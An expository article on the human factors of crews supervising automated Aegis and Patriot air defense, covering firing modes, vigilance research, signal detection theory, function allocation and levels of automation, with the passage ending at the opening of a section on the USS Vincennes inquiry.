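# Human factors lessons from supervisory control of automated air and missile defense

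## How crews supervise Aegis and Patriot

Aegis and Patriot are American air and missile defense systems. Aegis is the core of the combat system on the U.S. Navy's Ticonderoga-class cruisers, and American destroyers and several allied navies also use it. Patriot is carried on trucks, and the U.S. Army uses it to protect airfields, ports, cities and troops. *Patriot*, an overview from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts 18 countries that operate the system. Both systems connect a radar and guided missiles to a computer, which finds objects in the sky, sorts them by type and allegiance, ranks them by danger and can launch missiles at them. A crew monitors the computer from consoles and intervenes when someone judges it wrong.

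In supervisory control, a computer runs the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when needed. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) credits the term to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who used it for the whole range between fully manual and fully automatic control. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, have followed air-defense crews since the radar operators of the Second World War. A crew may let a missile through by waiting too long, or kill friendly pilots or civilians by firing at the wrong track. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and in 2003 Patriot batteries mistakenly destroyed two friendly aircraft, one British and one American.

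### Why the computer got the job

Targets became faster, and later more of them came at once. In the Second World War, naval gunners still followed aircraft by hand, and gunsights such as the Navy's Mark 14 corrected only for how far the target would move before the shell arrived. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces how supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then shortened the time a person had to react. Navies took the problem more seriously after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying anti-ship missiles in 1967.

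The size of raids was as important a reason for automation as their speed. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021) explains the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot as an answer to raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, is sympathetic to such weapons, but critics of automation accept this part of the case. One of them, John Hawley, is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considers the mechanics of shooting down a ballistic missile too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly.

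Automation also reduced the need for equipment and personnel. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a single Patriot radar did the work of nine radars in other systems of its kind, and Patriot needed fewer personnel. A battalion could have 192 missiles ready to fire, with six batteries, eight launchers per battery and four missiles per launcher.

### Who sits where

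The basic Patriot unit is the battery, and its crew works in the engagement control station, a windowless shelter on the back of a truck. The radar and launchers are unmanned during a battle, and the station controls them by cable and data link. Inside the station, the tactical control officer and the tactical control assistant each have a console, and a third soldier runs communications. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* by Bertuccelli (2004), an MIT student, the officer decides a track's identity and whether to engage it, while the assistant helps investigate the track and fires the missile.

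One level up, the battalion has a nearly identical shelter, the information and coordination central, which controls up to six batteries. A tactical director and a tactical director assistant sit at its two consoles. Its computer merges the tracks that the batteries report and resolves conflicts when two batteries identify the same object differently. It also determines which battery should engage each target, except for ballistic missiles. The Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* describes separate voice circuits between the battalion and its parent brigade, one for the tactical directors to discuss identification and another for their assistants to pass engagement orders. An Air Force authority is above the Army units, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had to authorize any Patriot shot. A battery that loses all contact can still fight alone under the last rules it received.

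An Aegis crew works in the ship's combat information center (CIC), the compartment from which it directs sensors and weapons. The captain is responsible for every missile the ship fires but can't stay in the CIC around the clock, so a tactical action officer stands watch there with delegated authority to release weapons. An air-warfare coordinator works under that officer and manages the air picture and the missiles. An identification supervisor works to identify each track, and a missile system supervisor handles the engagement from another console. Other sailors run the radar, the receivers that pick up foreign radar signals, and the data links to other ships.

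Two Patriot soldiers can lean over and point at each other's screens. In an Aegis ship's combat information center, people who each see part of the same kind of information pass much of it by headset to an officer who must combine it. The tactical action officer must also consider submarines and surface ships. Some researchers attribute the Vincennes disaster to the cognitive overload of commanders who were dealing with gunboats and a supposed air threat at once.

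### One track from first echo to intercept

The crew does part of its work before an object rises above the radar horizon, by entering instructions into the computer during setup. In the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), these include the terrain that blocks the radar's view, surveillance areas, priorities, launch zones and "engagement doctrines". A wrong entry can go unnoticed until it affects how the system handles a track.

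The computer steers the radar beam and, when echoes repeat consistently, opens a track, which is a running record of one object's position, speed, height and identity. No one has to do anything for this to happen, but an operator can narrow the search area, stop the radar from transmitting or drop a track that looks false.

The computer then classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and path with those expected of each class of object. The classes below matter most to a Patriot crew.

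- Aircraft, which the Army groups with cruise missiles as "air-breathing threats" because their engines need air. They can turn, slow down and change their minds, and many of them are friendly.
- Anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar transmissions. The likely target is the battery's own radar, so a crew may treat one as a matter of self-defense.
- Tactical ballistic missiles, such as the Iraqi Scud. The rocket burns only at the start of the flight, and the missile then follows a path that a computer can predict. Bertuccelli gives the flight time of one Iraqi type as three to four minutes.

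A track's classification largely determines how long the crew has to respond and whose permission it needs, so a mistake here affects every later step. In Hawley's account, people's job is to add outside information and context. For example, a person may know that friendly jets are due back on this route in ten minutes, which the radar return does not show.

Identification means determining whom a tracked object belongs to. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), radio equipment that sends an aircraft a coded query and checks for a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or outdated codes may fail to answer, so silence is poor evidence of an enemy. The computer can identify tracks automatically or leave the decision to the operator. The Army's 1987 manual lists the possible identities as friend, true friend,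 assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. An operator who doubts the computer's identification can send another IFF query, call up the track's flight history, ask the battalion what other sensors show, or override the computer by entering a different identity.

The crew or the computer must then decide whether to engage. The computer evaluates all the tracks together, identifies which are hostile and threatening, and ranks them in the order the battery should shoot. The crew may act on that list only as the rules of engagement allow. These are the orders that set when and against whom a force may fire. The Patriot console shows a short version of them, called the weapons control status. Under "weapons hold" a battery fires only in self-defense or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight" it fires only at tracks identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything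 not positively identified as a friend. A battery may therefore fire at the same unknown track under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

The computer picks a launcher, loads the missile's initial instructions and sends the firing signal. The crew has few choices at this point. It can fire one missile and check the result, fire two in quick succession, or fire two with a set delay between them. It can also keep launchers in standby, which stops them from firing even if the computer sends the firing signal.

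The radar then guides the missile toward the target. In the last phase, the missile relays what its own receiver picks up, which makes the final corrections more accurate. A person can still intervene. "Hold fire" stops the engagement and destroys any missile already on its way to that target. "Cease fire" stops further shots but lets a missile already in the air continue. "Engage hold" forbids automatic launches against one track. "Hold fire", "engage hold" and "weapons hold" are confusingly similar names for different commands on the same console, and someone trying to save a friendly aircraft has to pick the right one in seconds.

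An Aegis ship follows the same sequence with different equipment. Its radar opens tracks automatically, its computer compares them with stored criteria, and the ship guides its missiles. Its crew worries most about anti-ship missiles, which may fly so low that they come over the horizon with little time left to respond.

### Who has to act for a missile to leave

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops the engagement. Bertuccelli calls these arrangements management by consent and management by exception, respectively. Detection, classification, ranking and guidance are much the same in both modes. When an operator fails to act for a while because they are confused, distracted or talking on the radio, Patriot holds fire in semi-automatic mode but can fire in automatic mode.

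Crews select Patriot's operating mode with a push button. Hawley criticizes automatic as "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which operators can influence the computer's logic short of stopping it. The engineers had adapted that logic from Safeguard, a system for defense against nuclear missiles. Crews can limit automatic mode to one class of target. Hawley describes batteries in 2003 that were in automatic for ballistic missiles.

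Aegis offers more levels of automation. In the most manual mode, operators examine a track, assign a weapon and order the shot. At intermediate levels, the computer prepares and proposes an engagement, and a person gives the order to fire. In the most automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets preset conditions unless someone intervenes. The Navy calls these computer rules "doctrine". A rule might cover any track above a certain speed and below a certain height that is heading for the ship and gives no IFF reply. The crew writes the rules and switches them on or off as the situation changes. A Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes the general function as a way to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats".

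A captain controls an automatic engagement mostly beforehand, by deciding which rules are active and how narrow they are. A Navy training slide on surface ships in general, *Weapon Posture 1*, lists automatic tracking and engagement as available to the crew "at command discretion". Even in that posture, operators must take further action before any weapon can fire.

Writers disagree about what to call the middle of this range. Hawley describes the operator as "in the loop" in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and reserves "on the loop", or supervisory control, for automatic mode. Bode and Watts use a five-step scale that already places the human on the loop when a program selects targets and waits for approval. They argue that when an engagement runs at machine speed, the power to approve amounts to a time-limited veto, which automatic mode also offers. That seems right for a ballistic missile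 a few minutes from impact, but it is less convincing for a slow aircraft at long range, where a crew in semi-automatic mode may have time to ask several people what they know. Sheridan's broad definition of supervisory control covers both modes, and in both a person judges work that a computer has done.

### The work that remains

According to the Army's 1997 manual, the operator "can override any automatic engagement decision". Similarly, Work writes that both Aegis and Patriot can revert quickly to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. These statements describe the equipment accurately, but they don't address whether the operator will know when to override.

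Drzymala and colleagues, who interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, trainers and evaluators, say operators have to understand how the mission, the system's settings and their own roles fit together. They have to set the system up to match the mission, monitor and correctly interpret what it shows, respond, and adapt when conditions change or something new turns up. Most of this work is knowing what the computer is doing and why, rather than operating a weapon in the old sense. Sometimes the same person must manage the settings and the shooting at once, which the researchers list as a separate problem.

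In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its soldiers, Hawley (2007) found that operators were left with whatever tasks the automation could not handle. The designers had paid little explicit attention to what those tasks were, whether people could reasonably perform them, or how to train for them. Patriot crews moved from manual control to supervision over about 25 years, as each upgrade automated a little more of the work. They came to spend most of a shift watching for problems on a screen that showed none.

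## Radar operators, vigilance and signal detection, 1943–1966

Long, uneventful watches were a military problem before computers ran air defense. In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why Royal Air Force operators using airborne radar were missing German submarines. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025), he studied the operators' working conditions and then reproduced their main features in a laboratory. Also in 1943, he and his Cambridge colleague Kenneth Craik drafted notes for the RAF's Coastal Command on the best length for a radar watch.

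### The clock test

Mackworth's apparatus imitated the sweep of a radar display. A thin pointer, like the hand of a clock, moved around a plain white background in small, regular jumps. Occasionally it made a double jump, which the participant had to report. The participants were British military personnel, and each watch lasted two hours.

Detections fell steeply within the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Even highly motivated people had trouble avoiding it, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

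Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. According to Klein and Feltmate's review of 75 years of this research, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a half-hour break, feedback on performance or even a telephone call reduced or eliminated it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Amphetamines helped for a short time. The Medical Research Council's *Progress Report* (1946) describes experiments by Mackworth and his colleague D. Russell Davis on benzedrine and similar drugs for all three British services, which adopted practical rules for issuing them.

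*Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) describes American work from 1944 that found the same problem. Lindsley and colleagues had operators monitor simulated radar scopes, and the operators missed more signals as the watch went on.

### Air-defense watches in the laboratory

By 1961 the U.S. Army was planning to survey its own jobs for those that depended on vigilance. The plan, *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961), gave as its reason the demands that advanced weapons placed on their operators. Some of the most useful experiments took place at Fort Bliss in Texas, the Army's air-defense center. (General Michael Vane would put the question of vigilance to researchers again after the Patriot losses of 2003.)

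Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, report 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 red lamps, which lit one after another, completing 12 circuits a minute. The trainee had to press a button whenever a lamp failed to light in its turn. Between 6 and 24 of the 14,400 flashes due each hour were missing.

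Ten-minute breaks between half-hour watches kept detections almost level, while trainees without breaks detected fewer signals over time. Pairs who could tell each other about signals also held steady for 90 minutes. Members of pairs who shared a booth but could not discuss the signals did not do significantly better individually than people working alone. Most of the benefit of pairing therefore probably came from having two chances to catch each signal. Partners' scores also tended to be similar, with correlations above 0.7, so a weak watcher often sat beside another weak one, and a second watcher added less than if the scores had been unrelated.

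Trainees who earned 20 cents for each detection and lost 20 cents for each miss did better than the others for only 20 minutes. After the payments stopped, they did worse than trainees who had never received them. Surprise visits from a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant, who pointed out missed signals, raised detections throughout a watch of more than two hours, although performance still declined. The visitor's rank made no measurable difference. Feedback did not reliably improve performance, although Mackworth had found that it did. Bergum and Lehr concluded that vigilance depended more on motivation than on learning.

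Adams doubted that such simple tasks had much to do with modern air defense. His display simulated a 1,000-mile surveillance area with six aircraft symbols, and participants watched for the letter beside a symbol to change from G to F. Each change stayed on the screen for 20 seconds. Over three hours, participants caught nearly every change. Their responses slowed, but the average slowing was almost always less than a second, and it disappeared when they also had to make a simple decision about the symbol's position and number. Nine consecutive days of watching produced no cumulative decline. Adams concluded that the decrement was "no serious threat to most man-machine systems".

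Adams's results are good evidence about a display that marks each change and keeps it visible until someone responds. They are weaker evidence about a quiet watch, because his participants saw a change every minute or every five minutes on average, and an air-defense crew may wait days for a hostile track. They also don't cover cases in which the computer misidentifies a friendly aircraft, because no letter changes then and the operator has to notice that a steady, plausible symbol is wrong.

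### From radar receivers to human observers

Early vigilance studies mostly counted detections and paid little attention to false reports. Detection counts alone make it hard to compare operators, since someone who reports every flicker on the screen will miss nothing. Radar engineers had the same difficulty, because a receiver set to respond to very faint echoes will also respond to noise.

The engineers' solution came from the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector in the early 1950s. Acoustics Today (2021) credits their colleague Wilson Tanner with applying those ideas to human perception. Tanner and Swets (1954) used them in *A decision-making theory of visual detection* to analyze how people detect a light against a uniformly lit background. David Green and John Swets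 then published a general account as a book in 1966. The field still uses the engineering name "receiver operating characteristic" for the curve that shows how detections and false reports rise together as an observer becomes more willing to say yes.

Signal detection theory treats each judgment as a choice made on noisy evidence. Applied to air defense, hostile tracks are the signal and all other tracks are the noise. Engaging a hostile track is a hit, and holding fire on one is a miss. Engaging any other track is a false alarm, and holding fire on one is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of hostile tracks the crew engages, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of other tracks it engages.

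Suppose that the crew's evidence about a track comes down to one number, which is higher the more hostile the track looks. Hostile tracks score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both follow normal curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

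Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A crew with H = 84% and F = 16% therefore has a d′ of about 2.

The criterion is the amount of evidence that the crew requires before it engages. One way to express it is as a ratio, β (beta), which states how many times likelier the evidence must be if the track is hostile than if it isn't. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the value that gives the best average result:

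β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

The first bracket raises β when hostile tracks are rare, and the second lowers it when a miss would be very harmful. These effects can conflict, as they do for airport baggage screeners, who almost never see a bomb but must not let one through. Landy cites evidence that people set their criterion poorly when one outcome is much more common than the other.

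If a crew has a d′ of 2, sees ten non-hostile tracks for every hostile one, and treats both kinds of error as equally serious, its best β is 10. Its threshold on the evidence scale, measured from the average non-hostile track, is then d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ = 1 + 2.30/2, or about 2.15 standard deviations. With that threshold, the crew would shoot at about 1.6% of non-hostile tracks and about 44% of hostile ones, so it would miss more than half of the hostile tracks.

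If the crew comes to fear a miss and gives ten times as much weight to getting hostile tracks right, β falls to 1 and the threshold drops to one standard deviation. The crew now hits about 84% of hostile tracks but wrongly engages about 16% of the others, although neither the radar nor the crew's skill has changed. With ten other tracks for every hostile one, its wrong engagements outnumber its right ones. To hit 84% of hostile tracks while still engaging only 1.6% of the others, the crew would need a d′ of about 3.15, which means better evidence or better judgment of it.

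Commanders set part of this criterion by order. Changing a Patriot battery's status from "weapons tight" to "weapons free" allows it to fire on weaker evidence, regardless of how its operators assess the track.

### What declines during a watch

Signal detection theory gave researchers two ways to explain the vigilance decrement. Operators may become worse at telling signals from noise, so that d′ falls, or they may adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a doubtful signal, so that β rises. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent made this distinction at a symposium in 1961 and said he strongly suspected that the criterion was what changed.

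The first published tests disagreed. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, although their participants hadn't shown the usual fall in detections. The same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a clear loss of sensitivity when people watched for a brief pause in a steadily moving clock hand. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that both results could be right. He found in his review of the literature that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In his own listening experiment, the criterion became stricter under all conditions.

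Later researchers disagreed about whether sensitivity declines. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis by See and colleagues of 138 experimental conditions, most of which showed some loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues then objected that many modern tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. When the false-alarm rate is already near zero, it can't fall further, so a stricter criterion lowers only the hit rate and looks like a loss of sensitivity. They added deceptive non-signals to a task, and when they compared responses to these with responses to real signals, the apparent loss disappeared.

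Lapses of attention are another possible explanation. An operator who looks away or daydreams for a minute reports nothing, whether or not there is a signal, and under the standard formulas this can look like a change in both sensitivity and criterion. One recent study found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies using the same method supported only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

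None of this explains why the changes happen. According to resource theories, watching is demanding and uses up a limited supply of attention, so the mental workload of a quiet watch is higher than it looks. In other theories, the cause is monotony, which lets the mind wander. A third explanation is that people start out expecting too many signals and gradually adjust to how few there are, which would make some of the decline a reasonable response to experience. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this third explanation. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will be enough, since several causes probably operate at once and in proportions that vary by task. They also think it is unwarranted to conclude that no kind of watch involves a real loss of sensitivity.

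The effect on an air-defense crew depends on the firing mode. In semi-automatic mode, a crew that grows reluctant to report threats will let more hostile tracks through but will also shoot at fewer friendly ones. In automatic mode, the signal to detect is the computer's mistake, so an operator who is reluctant to intervene or whose attention lapses puts friendly aircraft at risk.

### A crew is not a single observer

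In 2004, Bertuccelli tried to apply signal detection theory to Patriot and found that it didn't fit well. The false targets that had appeared on Patriot displays should have made crews more cautious, but the crews didn't seem to change their threshold or lose trust in the system. He conjectured that a fuller model would have to include time and pressure.

The costs are also hard to estimate. Bertuccelli estimated that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken engagement of a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. With costs of a thousand lives for a miss and ten for a mistaken engagement, and the same ten-to-one mix of tracks and d′ of 2, the best β is 0.1. The crew should then engage 98% of hostile tracks and 56% of all the others. No air force would fly under such a policy. The calculation goes wrong partly because it applies the cost of a missed ballistic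 missile to every track, including slow aircraft that a crew could watch for longer.

The largest omission from the basic model is time. The model has one observation followed by one answer, but a crew may follow a track for several minutes, gathering more evidence, and has to decide when to stop looking as well as what the track is. More evidence should raise d′, and in the ideal case four independent looks double it. But repeated looks at the same display are seldom independent. If a transponder is broken or the computer has attached the wrong identity to a track, every look will contain the same error.

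In a crew, several people also share the judgment. Each has their own criterion, and the officer who decides whether to fire may not know how strict the others' criteria are. If an assistant says "possible hostile" on slight evidence, to be safe, the officer can take it as independent confirmation of what the screen shows.

Real crews make too few decisions in combat to estimate d′, which takes many hits and false alarms. A battery may engage only a handful of tracks in a war. Vigilance researchers had met a milder form of this problem in the laboratory, where people made so few false alarms that the psychologist Donald Norman advised changing the task to produce more. The vigilance researcher Harry Jerison objected that this might remove the features that made the task worth studying.

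In Aegis and Patriot, the computer also applies a criterion before anyone looks at the screen. The system's designers and the crew's setup choices determine how much evidence it takes to label an unknown track hostile, and the operator then judges a label that already reflects those choices.

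## Dividing tasks between people and machines, 1951–1978

Mackworth's clock experiments soon affected the larger question of how much of a control system's work people should do, which human factors specialists call function allocation. Most accounts of it begin with *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts of Ohio State University.

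### The 1951 list

The Air Navigation Development Board paid for the work. It was planning equipment for American airways with the Civil Aeronautics Administration, the Air Force and the Navy, and wanted a long-range research program to accompany it. Ten psychologists, two of them from Air Force laboratories, visited manufacturers and control centers in the summer of 1950 and wrote a first draft that August. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, wrote in his foreword that psychologists had spent most of the century fitting people to machines and had begun fitting machines to people mainly because of military needs.

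The group considered four arrangements for future air traffic control. Machines could do everything, with or without people monitoring them. People could also perform certain critical functions within a semi-automatic system, or keep primary control with help from better displays and computers. To help planners choose, the group listed what people and machines each did better.

They considered people better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgment. They considered machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculating), and doing many things at once.

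Some of these entries were based on measurements. The eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft after they saw their instruments, and an autopilot would have started much sooner. The authors admitted that other statements were closer to informed opinion. They thought people might cope with overload better than machines, because switchboard operators could probably have connected some calls in disasters that shut down automatic telephone exchanges. They also warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build, and they called their comparisons a starting point.

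Fitts and his colleagues had little confidence in people as monitors. They cited Mackworth's results and added that a person who has not been following the traffic can't take over intelligently when the machine fails. They recommended that people do the work and a machine prevent dangerous errors, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railroads already divided the work this way. Viteles expected readers to dispute the point, and Fitts's group proposed testing it in places such as power plants and military lookout posts. Patriot's automatic mode is close to the arrangement they advised against. But they were writing about aircraft, which, unlike ballistic missiles, a controller can tell to wait.

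### SAGE and the Naval Tactical Data System

The Air Force was already studying how people and equipment worked together in air defense. From 1952 to 1954, psychologists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, simulated a radar station under attack to see how its personnel behaved. According to *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a history of the experiments, the psychologists constantly had to intervene in the system they were trying to observe. They learned a good deal about staging an air battle in a laboratory but little about how best to combine people with machines.

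Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to defend North America against Soviet bombers, without a theory of how to divide tasks between people and machines. Everett, Zraket and Bennington explained in *Sage* that manual methods of coordinating air traffic and processing data were no longer adequate to the threat. The finished system linked 23 sites across the United States and Canada, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*.

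SAGE's computers received radar reports over telephone lines, calculated tracks and worked out where an interceptor could meet an intruder. At the consoles, operators pointed a light gun at a symbol to request information about an aircraft or give it an identification number. People also settled doubtful identities and chose which weapons to send. This division of labor, with computers calculating and people making judgments, closely resembles the 1951 list, whether or not the designers had it in mind.

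By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, but its influence continued through other systems. The Air Force had begun nearly two dozen computerized command and control systems in the late 1950s, and *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) traces most of them back to SAGE in some way.

The U.S. Navy first tested its Naval Tactical Data System at sea in the early 1960s. Operators did part of the tracking by hand. An operator found an echo on the radar screen, used a trackball to move a marker over it, and entered its position into the computer. The computer calculated the object's course and speed and moved a symbol along its predicted path, and the operator corrected the symbol when it drifted from the echo. The computer also exchanged tracks with other ships by radio and recommended weapons, but officers decided whether to fire.

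Aegis, which entered service in 1983, also automated the first step, because its radar opens tracks without an operator. The boundary between person and machine had moved because better radar and computers were available, and moving it had not required anyone to settle whether people or machines were better detectors in general.

### Jordan's objection

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan asked why function allocation had made so little progress. Two experienced colleagues, Swain and Wohl, had complained that ten years of work had produced nothing better than the 1951 report. Jordan thought the method itself was at fault. He objected to comparing people with machines at all, though de Winter and Dodou (2011) note in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that he did not dispute the facts in the list.

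To compare people and machines, a designer has to describe both in the same terms, which in practice are the terms engineers use for machines. But once someone can describe a job exactly in those terms, an engineer can in principle build a machine that does it, probably better than a person. The comparison therefore tends to favor the machine, and designers end up trying to "design the man out of the system". Jordan preferred to treat people and machines as complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. He thought designers should plan tasks for the two working together.

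Aircraft identification illustrates his point. A good identification needs both the computer's quick checks and the operator's outside knowledge, so asking which of them does it better doesn't help much. The computer's label also affects how the operator looks at the track, so the operator may perform differently with the computer than when measured without it.

De Winter and Dodou reject part of this criticism. They argue that the 1951 list included judgment and inductive reasoning precisely because nobody could then describe them mechanically, and that the foreword contains a warning against relying only on a "machine" model of human behavior. Their reading is fair, but it only postpones Jordan's problem. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that if engineers could not build a machine to match a person at some function, that showed only that psychologists did not yet understand the function. Engineers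 have since built machines that do much of what the list reserved for people.

The other defense is that critics expected too much of the list. De Winter and Dodou treat it as a theory that people tend to automate whatever a machine does better, not as a procedure for designing a particular system. They quote Sheridan's complaint that engineers had taken it for a kind of gospel. Fitts himself said in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

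This defense is right about what the 1951 authors intended, but it gives designers little guidance. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an Army report on air defense, managers usually assign some functions to the computer before any analysis, and performance requirements determine others, so a systematic comparison applies only to the rest.

Hawley and colleagues also describe a blunter policy, "let the machine do it", which specialists associate with Alphonse Chapanis, who co-wrote the 1951 report. Under this policy, people get whatever tasks remain, as Patriot's operators did. The resulting job may demand too much or too little of them. Its tasks may also fit together so poorly that the operator can't form a clear idea of what the machine is doing. Hawley and colleagues consider this poor fit harder to notice than simple overload. In *Man versus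 Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), the engineer Mary Cummings found that designers had made little progress in more than 60 years on the general problem of dividing tasks between people and machines.

### Ten levels between manual and automatic

Thomas Sheridan came to the subject through space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft take so long that a person on Earth can't steer it from moment to moment. He proposed that people on the ground set goals and a computer on board carry them out.

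A similar difficulty exists under water, where commands sent without a cable usually travel as sound, at about 1,500 meters per second. An operator controlling a vehicle three kilometers away would wait about four seconds to learn the result of each movement. The Navy had a practical interest in the problem. Its Naval Ocean Systems Center was developing a mechanical arm for a free-swimming submersible, and the center named the Office of Naval Research as the sponsor of Sheridan's research at MIT.

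That research led to a report by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance. The report is now best known for its ten-level scale of automation. The 1951 list assigned each ability to either people or machines, but the scale describes several ways for a person and a computer to share a single decision, depending on who proposes an action, who approves it and who finds out about it afterwards.

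Sheridan later reworded the levels, and the table follows the 1992 version that Hawley and colleagues adapted. The air-defense examples are not part of the original scale.

| Level | What the computer does | Example in air defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The crew finds the target, aims and fires |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of actions | It lists every launcher that could engage the target |
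| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | It lists the three best launchers |
| 4 | Suggests one action | It recommends a launcher and a time to fire |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | It fires after the operator authorizes the shot |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It fires at the end of a countdown unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | It fires and reports the shot |
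| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | It fires and keeps a record that the operator can request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to | It fires and reports only the shots it selects for reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the operator | It fires without accepting any instruction |

### Patriot on the scale

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at level 5, because a missile launches only with an operator's consent. Automatic mode is closest to level 6, because the operator has a veto. However, Patriot does not guarantee the operator any particular amount of time to use it, so a launch that comes before anyone can react is more like level 7. "Hold fire" can also destroy a missile already in flight, and the scale has no level for a veto after the action has begun.

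Hawley and colleagues also use Sheridan's distinction between sharing and trading control. People and a computer share control when they control different parts of a task at the same time, and trade control when one takes over from the other. A Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode for a ballistic missile is trading control to the computer.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice between consent and veto can matter. Suppose the computer recommends engaging 1,000 tracks over many battles, of which 990 are hostile and 10 are friendly. The crew judges correctly every track it looks at, but distractions keep it from acting in time on one track in ten. At level 5 (consent), 99 hostile tracks escape and no friendly aircraft is lost. At level 6 (veto), the battery engages all the hostile tracks but also shoots down one friendly aircraft. A commander who fears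 missiles more than fratricide therefore has a reason to choose level 6.

If the crew instead always acts in time but accepts the computer's identification of every track, it approves all 1,000 engagements at level 5 and vetoes none at level 6. The battery therefore shoots at all ten friendly aircraft in either mode. The operator's power to consent protects friendly aircraft only if the operator can independently find out when the computer is wrong.

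The placement at level 5 or 6 describes only the decision to fire. In both modes, the computer has already classified the track without needing anyone's approval. Classification alone would be near level 7, since the computer assigns a class and displays it. Some of the evidence behind the class is nearer level 8, because operators see it only if they call up the track's flight history. A crew can therefore authorize every shot and still depend on a classification it had no part in. Hawley and colleagues attribute Patriot's fratricides in the Gulf wars to misclassified tracks.

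Classification can change the level at which the system operates. A battery may be in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft. If the computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for a ballistic missile, it handles that aircraft at level 6 instead of level 5, although the crew hasn't changed the mode. A single number for the whole system can't represent this, and in 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues proposed rating each stage of the work separately.

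## What the inquiry into USS Vincennes found about the crew, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas in southern Iran on its way to Dubai. The captain turned a key to permit the shot, so a person had to consent, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Aegis had recorded the aircraft's altitude, speed and IFF code correctly, but people in the CIC believed that an Iranian fighter was diving toward them. This differs from the usual worry about requiring consent, which is that people will approve a computer's mistake.

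Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed his report and added endorsements. The two disagreed on some important points in their endorsements. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains all three documents.

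### Seven minutes in the CIC

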